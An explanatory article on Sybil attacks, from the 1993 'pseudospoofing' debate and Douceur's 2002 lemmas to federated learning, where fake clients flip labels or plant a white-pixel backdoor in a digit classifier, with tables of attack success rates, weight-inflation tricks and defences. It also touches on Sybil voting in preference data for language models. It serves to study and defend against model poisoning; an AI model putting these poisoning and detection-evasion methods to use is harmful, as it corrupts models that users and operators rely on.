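# Sybil attacks in federated learning and in preference data for language models

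## How many participants train one model together

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants to gain influence over a shared system. The term dates from 2002 and at first concerned computer networks. It also applies to federated learning, which trains a single machine-learning model on data held by many devices or institutions. A central computer combines the participants' contributions, usually without seeing the data behind them, and it may be unable to tell whether two contributions come from the same party. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) corrupted a model that reads handwritten digits with only two false participants.

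### Supervised training

Most of the models discussed here learn by supervised training, from examples that each pair an input with a label. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of this research, the input is a small greyscale image and the label is the digit it shows, from 0 to 9. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Even a modest network for this task can have more than a million of them. Given an image, the model returns a probability for each of the ten digits, and its answer is the most probable digit.

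A loss function measures how wrong the answer is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled digit. If the label is 1 and the model gives that digit a probability of 10%, the loss is about 2.3; at 90% it is about 0.1. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. Training moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

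w ← w − η∇ℓ(w)

Here w denotes all the parameters, ℓ the loss, ∇ℓ its gradient and η the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice, the computer averages the gradient over a small batch of examples, takes a step, and moves on to the next batch.

This procedure does not check the labels. If a picture of a 1 is labeled 7, training on it raises the probability that the model assigns to 7 for similar pictures. If some pictures of 1s are labeled correctly and others that look the same are labeled 7, the loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the proportions of the two labels. A slight majority of false labels is therefore enough to change the model's answer from 1 to 7.

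### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name. They worked at Google and had mobile phones in mind. In their terms, the participants that hold the data are clients and the computer that coordinates them is the server. Training proceeds in rounds, which Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break down into five steps:

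1. The server picks a set of clients that meet its conditions. A phone, for instance, may have to be idle, plugged in and on wi-fi.
2. These clients download the current parameters of the shared model and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data, and so arrives at slightly different parameters.
4. The clients send back their changes to the parameters, known as updates, and the server combines them.
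5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, from which the next round starts.

In the "cross-device" setting, the clients are devices such as phones. Avent and colleagues give a typical population of one million to ten billion devices, from which the server picks 50 to 5,000 for each round. Training a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, or one to ten days. In the "cross-silo" setting, the clients are institutions. There are typically between two and a hundred of them, and most take part in every round.

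The standard rule for combining the updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Let Δₖ be the update from client k, nₖ the number of training examples on that client, and n the total number of examples on all the clients in the round. The server then computes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ/n) Δₖ

where wₜ is the shared model at the start of round t. The reason for the weights nₖ/n is easiest to see when every client takes just one gradient step on all of its data. The weighted average of those steps is exactly the step that a single computer would have taken with all the data in one place, and each example counts equally, whoever holds it. FedAvg lets clients take many steps before they report, which saves communication but breaks the exact equality. It works well all the same, at least when the clients start from a common model. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit classifiers that had started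 from different random parameters and got a bad model; when the two had started from the same parameters, the average was better than either.

The weights depend on how much data each client declares. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) note in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that the server has no effective way to check these numbers, because it does not see the data. If ten clients have 600 pictures each, each has a weight of 10%. If one of them falsely declares 6,000 pictures, its weight rises to 6,000/11,400, or about 53%. It could reach the same share by joining ten times with 600 pictures each time, since the average treats ten identical clients the same as one client with ten times the data. A server that ignores or caps the declared numbers prevents the first attack but not the second. The second is also harder to notice, because every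 declared number looks ordinary.

Clients can damage a model by overstating how much data they have, even when all their labels are right. Shi and colleagues trained an image classifier with 20 clients. The honest clients had 2,500 pictures each, while the dishonest ones had 100 each but declared about as many as the others, so the server gave their poorly trained updates about the same weight. With eight dishonest clients, accuracy fell by 20%, even though the server used defences designed to discard suspicious updates.

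### Why the data stay with the clients

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word learns best from what people type, which differs a good deal from the web pages a company could collect instead. Typed text also needs no separate labeling, because the next word the user enters is the correct prediction. But it includes passwords and private messages, so McMahan and colleagues proposed federated learning as a way to learn from such text without storing it centrally. According to *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), the developers of the SwiftKey keyboard did train models centrally on users' typing for some languages, but privacy regulation restricted them to data from 2018 or earlier.

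Hospitals and banks also hold records that would improve a common model for diagnosis or fraud detection, but confidentiality or the law may prevent them from sharing those records. Federated learning lets them exchange model updates instead. Updates reveal less than raw data but can still leak information. In some simple language models, the non-zero entries of an update show exactly which words the user typed. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. This helps privacy but also makes a bad update harder to find.

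Some federated learning systems no longer keep training data on the client. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Google now uses to train models for its Gboard keyboard. Phones upload encrypted training data, which only programs published in advance can process, inside sealed server hardware that the operator cannot look into. For one Japanese model, the server gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days. Under the older system, training a model for the same language took 38 days and used 8.5 million devices. A published program could in principle screen the uploads for false labels, but the people who run the service still cannot read them. Research on Sybil attacks almost always assumes the older arrangement, in which the data stay on the client and the server receives only updates.

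### Data that differ from client to client

Statisticians call data IID ("independent and identically distributed") when every example is drawn separately from one common source. Data on clients are IID if each client holds, in effect, a random sample of the whole, and non-IID if the clients' data differ systematically. McMahan and colleagues tested both cases by dividing the 60,000 training pictures of MNIST among 100 clients. For the IID version, they shuffled the pictures and gave 600 to each client. For the non-IID version, they sorted the pictures by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each client two blocks, so that most clients saw only two of the ten digits. With the same training settings, FedAvg reached 99% accuracy after 20 rounds on the IID data and after 229 rounds on the non-IID data. Averaging was much slower in the non-IID case but still worked, even though the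 clients were learning to recognise different digits.

Real data are usually non-IID, and in more than one way. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) separates differences in labels, such as those between hospitals that specialise in different diseases, from differences in inputs, such as those between photographs of the city and of the country. Clients may also hold very different amounts of data.

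This variety in clients' data helps an attacker. If only one honest client has pictures of the digit 1, only one honest update in each round teaches the model what a 1 looks like, and the attacker has to outweigh only that client, however many others take part. The server also cannot treat an unusual update as a sign of bad intent, because the update from the only client with 1s will look unusual too.

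### Poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting a model by interfering with its training. A client can do this in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data, for example by relabelling all its pictures of 1s as 7s, and then runs the training program as intended. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the update itself. It might train honestly on its digits and then multiply the resulting update by −4, which pushes the shared model away from what it would have learned from the pictures.

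Every data-poisoning attack ends in some update, so an attacker who can send arbitrary updates (model poisoning) can do everything that false data can do, and probably more. Avent and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is provably stronger than data poisoning, though they knew of no formal result. Under plain averaging, a single client can wreck the model by sending an update with enormous values, but such an update is easy to notice or scale down. Poisoned data produce updates of normal size, so an attacker who wants more effect from them needs more weight in the average, which additional identities can provide.

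Attacks also differ in their aim. Untargeted poisoning lowers overall accuracy, so the model misreads all ten digits more often. Targeted poisoning causes one chosen error, such as reading 1s as 7s, while the model reads the other digits as well as before. A targeted attack is harder to detect because overall accuracy barely changes if the chosen error is rare enough.

In label flipping, the attacker trains on real examples after changing their labels to a wrong class, such as labeling images of the digit 1 as 7. Flipping labels at random across all the digits would be an untargeted attack, but in most work on Sybils the attacker flips one class into another.

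A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, planted one by turning the bottom right pixel of each training picture white and labelling all these pictures as 7s. If the attack succeeds, the model classifies ordinary digits correctly but labels any digit with the white pixel as a 7. An ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor, since its pictures lack the pixel. The pattern can also be a natural feature of the input. Avent and colleagues mention an attack that makes a model label every green car as a bird.

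### Sybils, fake clients and compromised clients

A Sybil is one of several identities that a single party presents as separate participants. In federated learning, the identities are clients, and the simplest Sybils are copies that all train on the same false data. Suppose all clients have equal weight and only one honest client has examples of the digit 1. A single malicious client that trains on 1s labelled as 7s influences the model about as much as the honest client does, and adding a second copy doubles the attacker's influence.

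The design of federated learning makes Sybil clients hard to spot. McMahan and colleagues saw a privacy benefit in averaging updates without using information about who sent them, since clients could then leave out identifying details and even send updates over an anonymising network such as Tor. In systems with millions of phones, the server typically keeps no client identifiers, and a given phone may take part only once in training a model. Participants are much easier to identify when they are a few hospitals with known names and addresses.

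*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) distinguishes fake clients, which the attacker creates, from compromised clients, which are real participants' devices under the attacker's control. To attack a digit classifier with fake clients, the attacker could simulate many Android phones on one computer and give each the same mislabelled 1s. With compromised clients, it would have to break into real phones, for instance with malware, and change the labels there. Fake clients are much cheaper. Research on them commonly assumes that they make up more than 10% of all clients, while work on compromised clients in large systems assumes less than 1%.

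Fake clients controlled by one party are clearly Sybils. Compromised clients are a less clear case, because each device belongs to a different real person. Fung and colleagues allow for both, and assume that an attacker will get past an account check by creating false accounts or taking over honest ones. Both kinds of client affect the averaging in the same way, because one party decides what several clients send. However, a check that every client belongs to a different person would keep out the fake clients and let the compromised ones through.

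Developers also train language models on the judgements of many people, who mark which of two answers they prefer or whether they approve of a single answer. These votes go into a reward that guides the model's later training. Here too, someone who votes under many names could have more influence on the reward than one person should.

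## Where the term comes from: Douceur's 2002 paper and its forerunners

### Pseudospoofing

An early word for posing as many people online was "pseudospoofing". L. Detweiler coined it on 18 October 1993 on the Cypherpunks mailing list, where programmers and privacy advocates discussed encryption and built tools for anonymous email. The word meant "misleading people into thinking that an identity is unique when it really isn't". Members had begun to complain about odd and quarrelsome messages sent through the list's own remailers, which hide a sender's address. Detweiler was less worried about openly anonymous messages than about ordinary-looking addresses, which everyone assumed belonged to different people. A few people could use pseudospoofing to simulate a majority and sway readers who defer to majorities.

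Detweiler proposed a rule limiting each member to one pseudonym for anonymous posts and one address presented as real. Most who replied rejected it. Eric Hughes, one of the list's founders, answered, "That which can never be enforced should not be prohibited," and added that the group's software was meant to let people hold several protected pseudonyms. Timothy May, another founder, disliked the idea of a state registry of persons and preferred to live with the problem. Nick Szabo doubted that a forum needed one vote per person, since members could judge support by the effort people put in, such as the code they wrote. Detweiler (1993) reposted the exchange to Usenet's public discussion groups six days later in *on the CYPHERPUNKS, PSEUDOSPOOFING, and POISON*.

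Szabo's answer works where readers can weigh what they read. Federated averaging is closer to a ballot, because ten identical updates count ten times.

A month later, Detweiler took a related problem to Phil Zimmermann, the author of the encryption program PGP. PGP has no central registry of its users' keys. Users sign the keys of people they know, and a user can trust a stranger's key if it carries enough signatures from people the user already trusts. Detweiler's question, which he reported to the list in *PRZ on Pseudospoofing* (1993), was what happens when invented people sign each other's keys. In *Is-A-Person Credentials* (1993), Hal Finney, another list member, sketched a remedy in the form of a cryptographic credential that would let others check whether a name was someone's "True Name".

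The term then reached research on peer-to-peer systems, networks in which the users' own computers do the work of a central server. Dingledine, Freedman and Molnar, in *Accountability*, a chapter of a 2001 book on such systems, credited Detweiler with the word. In their examples, one person registers with a web poll and votes 1,500 times, or collects extra space from a free web host under six or seven names. They thought the harm came from one person holding several false names, not from false names themselves. Ensuring that every pseudonym belonged to a different person would therefore be enough, but they expected this to be hardly easier than checking everyone's legal identity. Failing that, an operator could look for accounts that seem to have the same owner, or require so much for each new account that extra ones are not worth creating.

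### The name "Sybil"

John Douceur of Microsoft Research formally analyzed the problem in *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper for the first International Workshop on Peer-to-Peer Systems. The term in its title soon replaced the older one. Douceur thanked Brian Zill, a colleague at Microsoft, for suggesting the term, and cited the book behind it, Flora Rheta Schreiber's *Sybil*, a 1973 bestseller about a woman in treatment for multiple personalities. The writer Debbie Nathan later argued in *Sybil Exposed* that most of the story was based on a lie (WJCT, 2011).

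### Copies that all sit with one party

In a peer-to-peer storage network, a user's files sit on strangers' computers, any of which may break down or have a dishonest owner. The usual remedy is redundancy, or keeping several copies on different machines. For private data, the system may instead cut a file into pieces so that no single machine holds enough to read it. Both methods assume that the machines have different owners.

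Suppose 1,000 people contribute one computer each, and the system stores three copies of every file on three machines picked at random. One dishonest owner can destroy at most one copy of a file. If that owner registers 999 times, half of the 1,998 registered machines are actually the same computer, and all three copies of a file end up there about one time in eight. The owner can then delete the file, even though the system's records show copies on three separate machines. Keeping more copies makes this rarer, but the owner can respond by registering more machines.

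Douceur asked whether the participants could prevent this by themselves. His model distinguishes entities, the actual parties on the network, from identities, the names under which they appear. Every entity has one connection to a shared medium, and whatever it sends reaches all the others within a limited time. Correct entities follow the rules and present one identity each, while faulty entities can do anything their resources permit, including presenting several identities. The model excludes direct cables between participants, because a cable would already show that a separate machine is at the other end.

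An identity can be as simple as the fingerprint of a cryptographic key. Only the holder of the matching private key can use it, and they can prove ownership again in later sessions. But anyone can generate a thousand such keys, so although cryptography can show that two messages come from the same identity, it can't show whether two identities belong to the same entity.

Douceur assumed better conditions for honest participants than a real network provides. In his model, for instance, messages always arrive and nobody can flood anyone else's connection. This strengthens his negative results, since an attack that works under these conditions should also work on the internet.

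An honest participant, the "local entity", has to decide which identities to accept. Without a trusted agency, it can test identities itself or accept those vouched for by identities it has already accepted. Douceur proved two lemmas about each method.

### Testing identities directly

Two unfamiliar identities can prove that they belong to different participants only by doing something that one participant could not do alone. The local entity can therefore give every identity a task that takes up most of a participant's capacity. Douceur described one such task for each of three resources. To test communication, the local entity asks for replies and accepts only those that arrive within a short interval. To test storage, it sends each identity a large amount of incompressible data and later asks for excerpts. To test computing power, it gives each identity a puzzle to solve.

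The puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any string of characters into a number that looks random. The only known way to get a particular kind of output from a good hash function is to try one input after another. The local entity picks a large random value y and asks for two further values, x and z, such that

LSBₙ(hash(x | y | z)) = 0

where the vertical bars join the values into one string and LSBₙ stands for the last n binary digits of the result. With n = 20, about one try in a million succeeds. Dingledine and colleagues measured about 312,000 hashes a second on a desktop computer of the time, which would have needed a little over three seconds on average. Each further digit doubles the work, while checking an answer always takes a single hash. Such puzzles were already familiar from the fight against junk email. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had proposed in 1992 that senders attach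 a solved problem to every message, at a cost that an ordinary correspondent would barely notice but a bulk sender could not afford.

Under Lemma 1, a faulty entity with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can present up to ρ identities. The proof relies on the test being easy enough for the weakest participant to pass. If that participant has resources r, then g such participants can pass as g identities with total resources of g·r. A single entity with resources ρ·r can therefore present g identities for any whole number g up to ρ.

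If the weakest phone in a federated learning system can barely solve a puzzle within a ten-second limit, a server 1,000 times as powerful can solve 1,000 such puzzles in that time and join as 1,000 clients. Making the puzzle harder does not help, because the phone would need a longer limit to solve it, and the server would get the extra time too.

A system can tolerate fewer faulty entities when each one can present many identities. If the system works as long as no more than a fraction φ of identities are faulty, and each faulty entity can present g identities, Douceur put the fraction of faulty entities it can tolerate at φ/g. For φ = 1/3 and g = 1,000, that is one entity in 3,000. The formula is a little pessimistic because the false identities also add to the total. One server among 2,000 honest phones, for example, presents 1,000 of 3,000 identities, which is exactly a third. A system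 of this size could tolerate more than 600 dishonest members with one identity each, but only one member with 1,000 identities. Douceur allowed that some systems could accept such a loss.

By Lemma 2, one faulty entity can present any number of identities if the local entity does not test them all at the same time. The proof is that the faulty entity can pass the test under one name, then reuse the same resources to pass under the next. Even the weakest phone, solving one puzzle every ten seconds, could acquire 8,640 identities in a day.

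Testing storage is a partial defense. The local entity can keep asking for new excerpts of the data it sent, and a participant that has deleted one identity's data to make room for another's will eventually fail to answer. But the test only works if it fills most of a participant's disk, leaving little room for anything else. Douceur suggested that the local entity could at least send useful data, such as its own files, encrypted with a different key for each recipient.

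Simultaneous tests would be awkward in federated learning, where phones become available at different times. A server that tests each phone as it joins gives an attacker the opportunity described in lemma 2. The server also can't use the training as the test, because an attacker can compute one false update and send it under every name.

### Letting participants vouch for each other

In a large network, no participant can test all the others. The local entity might therefore accept a new identity if q identities it has already accepted vouch for it, much as PGP users rely on signatures.

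By lemma 3, a group of f faulty entities can then present an unlimited number of identities if it has at least q members or if its combined resources match those of q + f of the weakest participants. In the first case, each member passes one direct test, which gives the group the q accepted identities it needs. In the second, each member passes as many tests as its resources cover. Nobody can pass a fraction of a test, but each member has less than one test's worth of resources left over, so the group still gets at least q accepted identities. In both cases, these identities can vouch for any number of new ones, which never have to pass a test.

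With q = 10, ten dishonest phone owners are enough, or one with the power of eleven phones. The server in the earlier example could supply all the vouchers alone, even if the local entity required several hundred. A higher q also gives less protection as a network grows, because the number of faulty participants will probably grow too. Like the identities in this lemma, the invented people in Detweiler's question to Zimmermann needed only each other's signatures.

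Lemma 4 shows that a single faulty entity, however weak, can present |C|/q identities, rounded down, if each of the |C| correct entities tests newcomers at a time of its own choosing. The faulty entity divides the correct entities into that many groups of at least q members. It introduces itself to the first group under one name and passes their tests, then goes to the second group under another name, and so on. Each name ends up with at least q honest vouchers, so the local entity accepts them all.

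If there are 10,000 correct entities and q is 10, the weakest phone can obtain 1,000 identities in this way, as many as the powerful server got from lemma 1. Raising q to 100 reduces the number to 100, but each honest newcomer then has to satisfy 100 testers. This can happen without any honest participant making a mistake, because each one truthfully vouches that an identity passed a test but can't see that the same phone passed other tests under other names.

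The remedy is for everyone to test at the same time, which means that honest participants must answer many testers at once. This probably rules out storage tests, because the data from each tester takes up space of its own. Puzzles are more promising. A participant who receives puzzles y₁ to yₘ from m testers can put them all into one string and look for a single value w such that

LSBₙ(hash(0 | y₁ | y₂ | … | yₘ | w)) = 0

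Every tester can find its own y in the string and check the result, so one solution satisfies them all. This is why the original puzzle lets the solver choose text on both sides of y. If someone uses the trick to answer the same tester under two names, the tester can notice because the two complete strings are identical.

### What Douceur concluded

Douceur concluded that, where no logically central authority certifies identities, the attack is "always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions of resource parity and coordination". Preventing it by resource tests and vouching would require three conditions:

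1. All entities have nearly the same resources.
2. All of them test every identity at the same time, across the whole system.
3. For any identity accepted on the word of others, the required number of vouchers is greater than the number of faulty entities in the system.

He argued that designers of large systems could neither take these conditions for granted nor bring them about.

The word "logically" matters because the authority need not be a single office or machine, or even exist for this purpose. Douceur's example was CFS, a storage system that derived each machine's identity partly from its internet address. Extra identities required extra addresses, so CFS implicitly depended on the organisations that allocate addresses. A privacy feature proposed for IPv6, the newer internet protocol, would have undone much of that central allocation and with it the protection. Douceur advised designers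 to keep such dependencies in mind, because a change made for unrelated reasons can open a system to attack.

In *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* (2006), Levine, Shields and Margolin pointed out that Douceur gave no method for an authority to ensure that each entity receives only one identity. They thought that in practice somebody would have to check by hand or in person, and would also have to find and revoke stolen identities. Their survey covered 90 papers that mentioned the attack under either name. About half of them recommended certification or left the problem unsolved.

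The lemmas also concern the number of identities, not the damage they do. If an attack needs thousands of identities, a test or fee that makes each one expensive may deter it. Levine and colleagues favoured recurring fees, because an attacker who has bought hardware to pass a one-off test can keep using it. But they also noted that two identities were enough to attack the anonymity of Tor users. A moderate price per identity does little against an attacker who needs only two, which is also how many false clients Fung and colleagues used to corrupt a digit classifier.

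Douceur's result can apply to federated learning even though it has a central server. If the server does not know who its clients are, it is in the position of the local entity in Douceur's model, and both lemmas about direct tests apply to it. To do better, the operator has to certify the clients or rely on someone else who does, which is more practical for a few hospitals than for the users of a public app.

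### How the idea spread before 2018

Researchers soon found the attack in other kinds of networks. By 2003, Chris Karlof and David Wagner had considered it in wireless sensor networks, where small devices pass on each other's messages and one device that poses as several can distort the routes. In mobile networks, movement can reveal the attacker, because all the identities of a single device move together. Levine and colleagues also listed reputation scores on eBay, volunteer computing projects that accept the majority answer, and Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no reputation system of PageRank's type, in which scores depend only on the pattern of links, can be safe. An attacker can copy the whole network using false identities, and some identity in the copy will score at least as well as any original.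 Bitcoin, the digital currency launched in 2009, went back to puzzles but made influence proportional to computing power, so dividing one's computers among many names brings no advantage.

In social networks, researchers used friendships as evidence of which accounts were real. An attacker can invent thousands of accounts and link them to one another, but each link to an honest user requires that user's trust. The false accounts should therefore form a cluster with few links to everyone else. In 2006, SybilGuard used this pattern to limit how many false accounts an honest participant would accept, and in 2012 SybilRank applied a related idea to fake accounts on large social networks. Such methods work less well if honest users accept requests from strangers, or if an attacker creates many small groups instead of one large one. They also need a record of who trusts whom. Clients in federated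 learning usually have no links to one another, and the server has little to compare except the updates they send.

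## The 2018 experiment: two duplicate clients with false labels

Label flipping is older than federated learning. In *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020), Lyu, Yu and Yang trace it to a 2012 paper by Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov on poisoning support vector machines, an older type of classifier. These classifiers usually learn from one central collection of examples, so an attacker has to get false labels past whoever assembles it. In federated learning, nobody else sees a client's labels, and an attacker can gain influence over the model by adding more clients. Fung and colleagues at the University of British Columbia combined label flipping with false identities in August 2018. In slides for a later talk, they said that no earlier work had studied Sybils in federated learning.

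### Set-up and results

Ten honest clients each held the MNIST training pictures of a different digit. The model was a softmax classifier with one weight for each pair of pixel and digit (784 × 10 = 7,840 weights), plus one constant per digit. In each of 3,000 training rounds, every client drew 50 of its pictures at random, computed one gradient step and sent it to the server, which counted all clients equally. The Sybils followed the same procedure, but all their pictures were 1s labelled as 7s.

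The attack success rate is the share of 1s in the test set that the final model reads as 7s.

| | No Sybils | One Sybil | Two Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s read as 7s (attack success rate) | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| 1s read correctly | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Other digits read correctly | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

Two Sybils were enough for the attack to succeed against ten honest clients, and they did little damage to the model's reading of the other nine digits. Without an attack, the model misread 3.5% of the 1s as digits other than 7. With two Sybils, that share was 3.8%, so the attack made the model misread as 7s practically all the 1s it would otherwise have read correctly.

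Anyone with a set of correctly labelled test pictures would notice this attack. If all ten digits are equally common, overall accuracy falls from about 91% to 80%, and a separate check of the 1s would show that the model gets them all wrong. Fung and colleagues assumed that the server has no such test set. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* that the attack would also be harder to notice in a task with more classes. With 100 equally common classes, getting every example of one class wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

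### Why two Sybils were enough

The result follows from how a softmax classifier learns. It treats a picture x as a list of 784 brightness values and gives each digit j a score zⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ, where wⱼ holds the digit's weights and bⱼ its constant. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

If the loss is the negative logarithm of the labelled digit's probability, its gradient with respect to wⱼ is (pⱼ − yⱼ)x, where yⱼ is 1 for the labelled digit and 0 for all others. A step on a correctly labelled 1 therefore adds η(1 − p₁)x to w₁. A step on the same picture labelled 7 subtracts ηp₁x from w₁ and adds η(1 − p₇)x to w₇.

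Suppose that h honest clients hold only 1s, s Sybils hold only 1s labelled as 7s, and the server averages N clients with equal weight. If all pictures of 1s are similar enough to treat as one picture x, they change w₁ in each round by

(η/N) [h(1 − p₁) − s·p₁] x = (η/N) [h − (h + s)p₁] x

This is zero when p₁ = h/(h + s). The same calculation for w₇ gives p₇ = s/(h + s). The total number of clients, N, affects only how quickly the model reaches these probabilities. The nine honest clients with other digits also change w₁ and w₇, but they never train on a picture of a 1, so they don't correct the false label.

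In the experiment, h was 1. One Sybil should therefore produce a tie, with a probability of one half for each answer, and two should raise the probability of a 7 to two thirds. The model always answers with the most probable digit, so if 7 is twice as probable as 1 for a typical picture of a 1, the model answers 7 for nearly all of them. That is why the success rate reached 96% rather than 67%. In a tie, the answer for each picture probably depends on details such as how much that 1 looks like a 7.

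Fung and colleagues later repeated the attack with zero to nine Sybils. The success rate again rose sharply once the Sybils outnumbered the one honest client with examples of the digit.

### When more honest clients hold the digit

If five honest clients held only 1s, two Sybils would give the 7 a probability of 2/7, or about 29%, and the model would still read most 1s correctly. Five Sybils would produce a tie, and six would give the attacker a narrow lead by raising the probability to 6/11, or 55%. Matching the original experiment's two-to-one advantage would take ten. The number of clients without 1s makes no difference. If five of 1,000 honest clients hold the digit, six Sybils can outweigh them while making up 0.6% of all participants.

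Counting clients works here because each one trains on a single digit. If clients hold a mixture of digits, one has to count pictures instead. If each of the ten honest clients holds a random sample of all digits, about five of the 50 pictures in each client's batch are 1s, so the honest clients contribute about 50 correctly labelled 1s per round. A single Sybil that holds only mislabelled 1s also contributes 50, so two Sybils again have a two-to-one lead. Spreading the honest data more evenly does not help in this case, because the total number of honest 1s stays the same. A Sybil that kept the normal mixture of digits and changed only the labels of its 1s would contribute about five false labels per round, and the attacker would need eleven such Sybils to get ahead.

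This may explain why researchers disagree about how dangerous label flipping is. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, lists it among the most widely discussed attacks, but also cites work in which averaging diluted the mislabelled data and made the attack largely ineffective. Such dilution is expected when a few attackers target a class that many honest clients have plenty of examples of.

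Each additional honest client that holds the class raises the number of Sybils an attacker needs, and the attacker usually does not know how many such clients there are. Fung and colleagues called this contest a "blind tug-of-war". The attacker does get some feedback, because the server sends every participating client the current model. It can test that model on its own images of 1s and add Sybils until the predictions change.

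Honest clients counteract backdoors less, because few or none of them have data that contradict the backdoor. In the white-pixel attack, the corner pixel is black, with a brightness value of zero, in every honest picture. The gradient (pⱼ − yⱼ)x is then zero for the weights attached to that pixel, so only the attacker's pictures train them. Also in 2018, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that one client can plant a backdoor in a single round by scaling up its update until it dominates the average. This attack needs no Sybils, but a server that checks the size of updates can detect it.

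### Copying data instead of clients

Fung and colleagues wrote that all clients have equal influence. They acknowledged in a footnote that federated learning weights clients by their number of examples, but said an attacker can easily raise that number "by generating more data or by cloning their dataset".

Suppose ten honest clients have 6,000 pictures each and one attacker has 6,000 falsely labeled 1s. Under FedAvg, the attacker's weight is 6,000/66,000, or 1/11. If the attacker duplicates every picture, its weight rises to 12,000/72,000, or 1/6, the same as the combined weight of two Sybils with 6,000 pictures each. Duplicating the pictures does not change their average gradient, so for a single gradient step on all the data, one client with doubled data has exactly the same effect as two clients.

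This attacker really has 12,000 records, which makes it harder to detect than a client that only declares a false number. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, propose that the server estimate each client's amount of data from the training it appears to have done. They tested this against one client out of 100 that declared three times its true amount. Without the check, the false declaration lowered FedAvg's accuracy by 2.58% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. But a client that actually trains on three copies of its data would probably pass the check, because it does three times the work.

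The server can also limit the weight it gives to clients that declare many examples. Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, had a single client declare ten million examples in a digit task with 60,000 real ones, which gave it more than 99% of the total weight. Accuracy fell quickly, even when the server used a median instead of the mean. Ignoring the declared numbers made the model less accurate when everyone was honest, because the clients differed greatly in how much data they had. Portnoy and colleagues instead reduced large declarations until no tenth of the clients could hold more than half the weight. This reduced accuracy only slightly and, combined with a median or a similar rule, withstood the attack. The method assumes that attackers make up at most a tenth of the clients, but someone who can register any number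 of clients can exceed that share.

### Limits of the experiment

The 2018 conditions favoured the attacker. The classifier had fewer than 8,000 parameters, and each honest client held examples of only one digit, an even more extreme division than the two digits per client that McMahan and colleagues had used. In 2020 Fung and colleagues added face-recognition networks with up to 128 million parameters, but mainly to test their defence, FoolsGold.

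All clients, including the Sybils, took part in every round. That is plausible for a group of hospitals but not for phones training a keyboard model. If a server picks 1,000 of a million phones in each of 1,000 rounds, each phone takes part once on average, and two Sybils will rarely be in the same round.

Tolpegin and colleagues tested label flipping under conditions closer to these. They divided CIFAR-10 at random among 50 participants, and the server picked five of them in each of 200 rounds. The malicious participants relabelled their dog pictures as cats and left their other pictures alone. Without an attack, the model recognised about 69% of the dogs in the test set. This fell to 61% with five malicious participants, 44% with ten, 20% with 15 and zero with 20. Overall accuracy dropped only from 78.3% to 74.4% with 20 malicious participants.

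Every participant had about the same number of dog images, so the formula for the softmax classifier predicts a tie between the true and false labels when half the participants are malicious. The model failed at a smaller share, which suggests that the formula is only a rough guide for deeper networks trained for many steps between averages. Still, two malicious participants out of 50 lowered accuracy on dogs by only about three percentage points, whereas two Sybils among twelve clients had stopped the model from recognizing the digit 1.

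The timing of the attack also mattered. When the malicious participants stopped after round 75, the model recovered and usually ended up as good as one that was never attacked. When the attack began at round 75, with a tenth of the participants malicious, the final model recognised 57.5% of dogs if at least one malicious participant took part in the last round, and 73.1% if none did. An attacker therefore benefits from having Sybils available late in training. Tolpegin and colleagues note that malicious devices that are always plugged in and on wi-fi could take part more often than honest ones, particularly during the day, when people use their phones.

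### Kinds of Sybils

The Sybils in the 2018 experiment all used the same data and did not communicate with each other. In their 2020 paper, Fung and colleagues classified other possible attacks by the Sybils' data, their coordination, and how they join and leave (churn).

| Aspect | Strategy | What the Sybils do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Clones | Train on identical data |
| | Act-alikes | Train on different data |
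| | Clowns | Send artificial updates that do not come from training data |
| Coordination | Uncoordinated | Act without exchanging information |
| | Swarm | Exchange information occasionally |
| | Puppets | Coordinate in every round |
| Churn | Remainers | Join and stay |
| | Churners | Join and leave, and perhaps return |

In these terms, the original attack used uncoordinated clones that remained throughout. The clones' updates still differ, because each clone draws its own random batch from the shared pictures. Act-alikes could divide a larger collection of false 1s among themselves, which would make their updates differ more. Clowns skip training and construct an update directly, for example by reversing or enlarging an honest one. Most attacks known in 2020 used artificial updates, and most were uncoordinated.

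A Sybil can stay and build up a good record before it attacks, or it can leave and return under a new name, which prevents the server from connecting its old updates with its new ones. Fung and colleagues knew of no attack or defence that made use of such churn.

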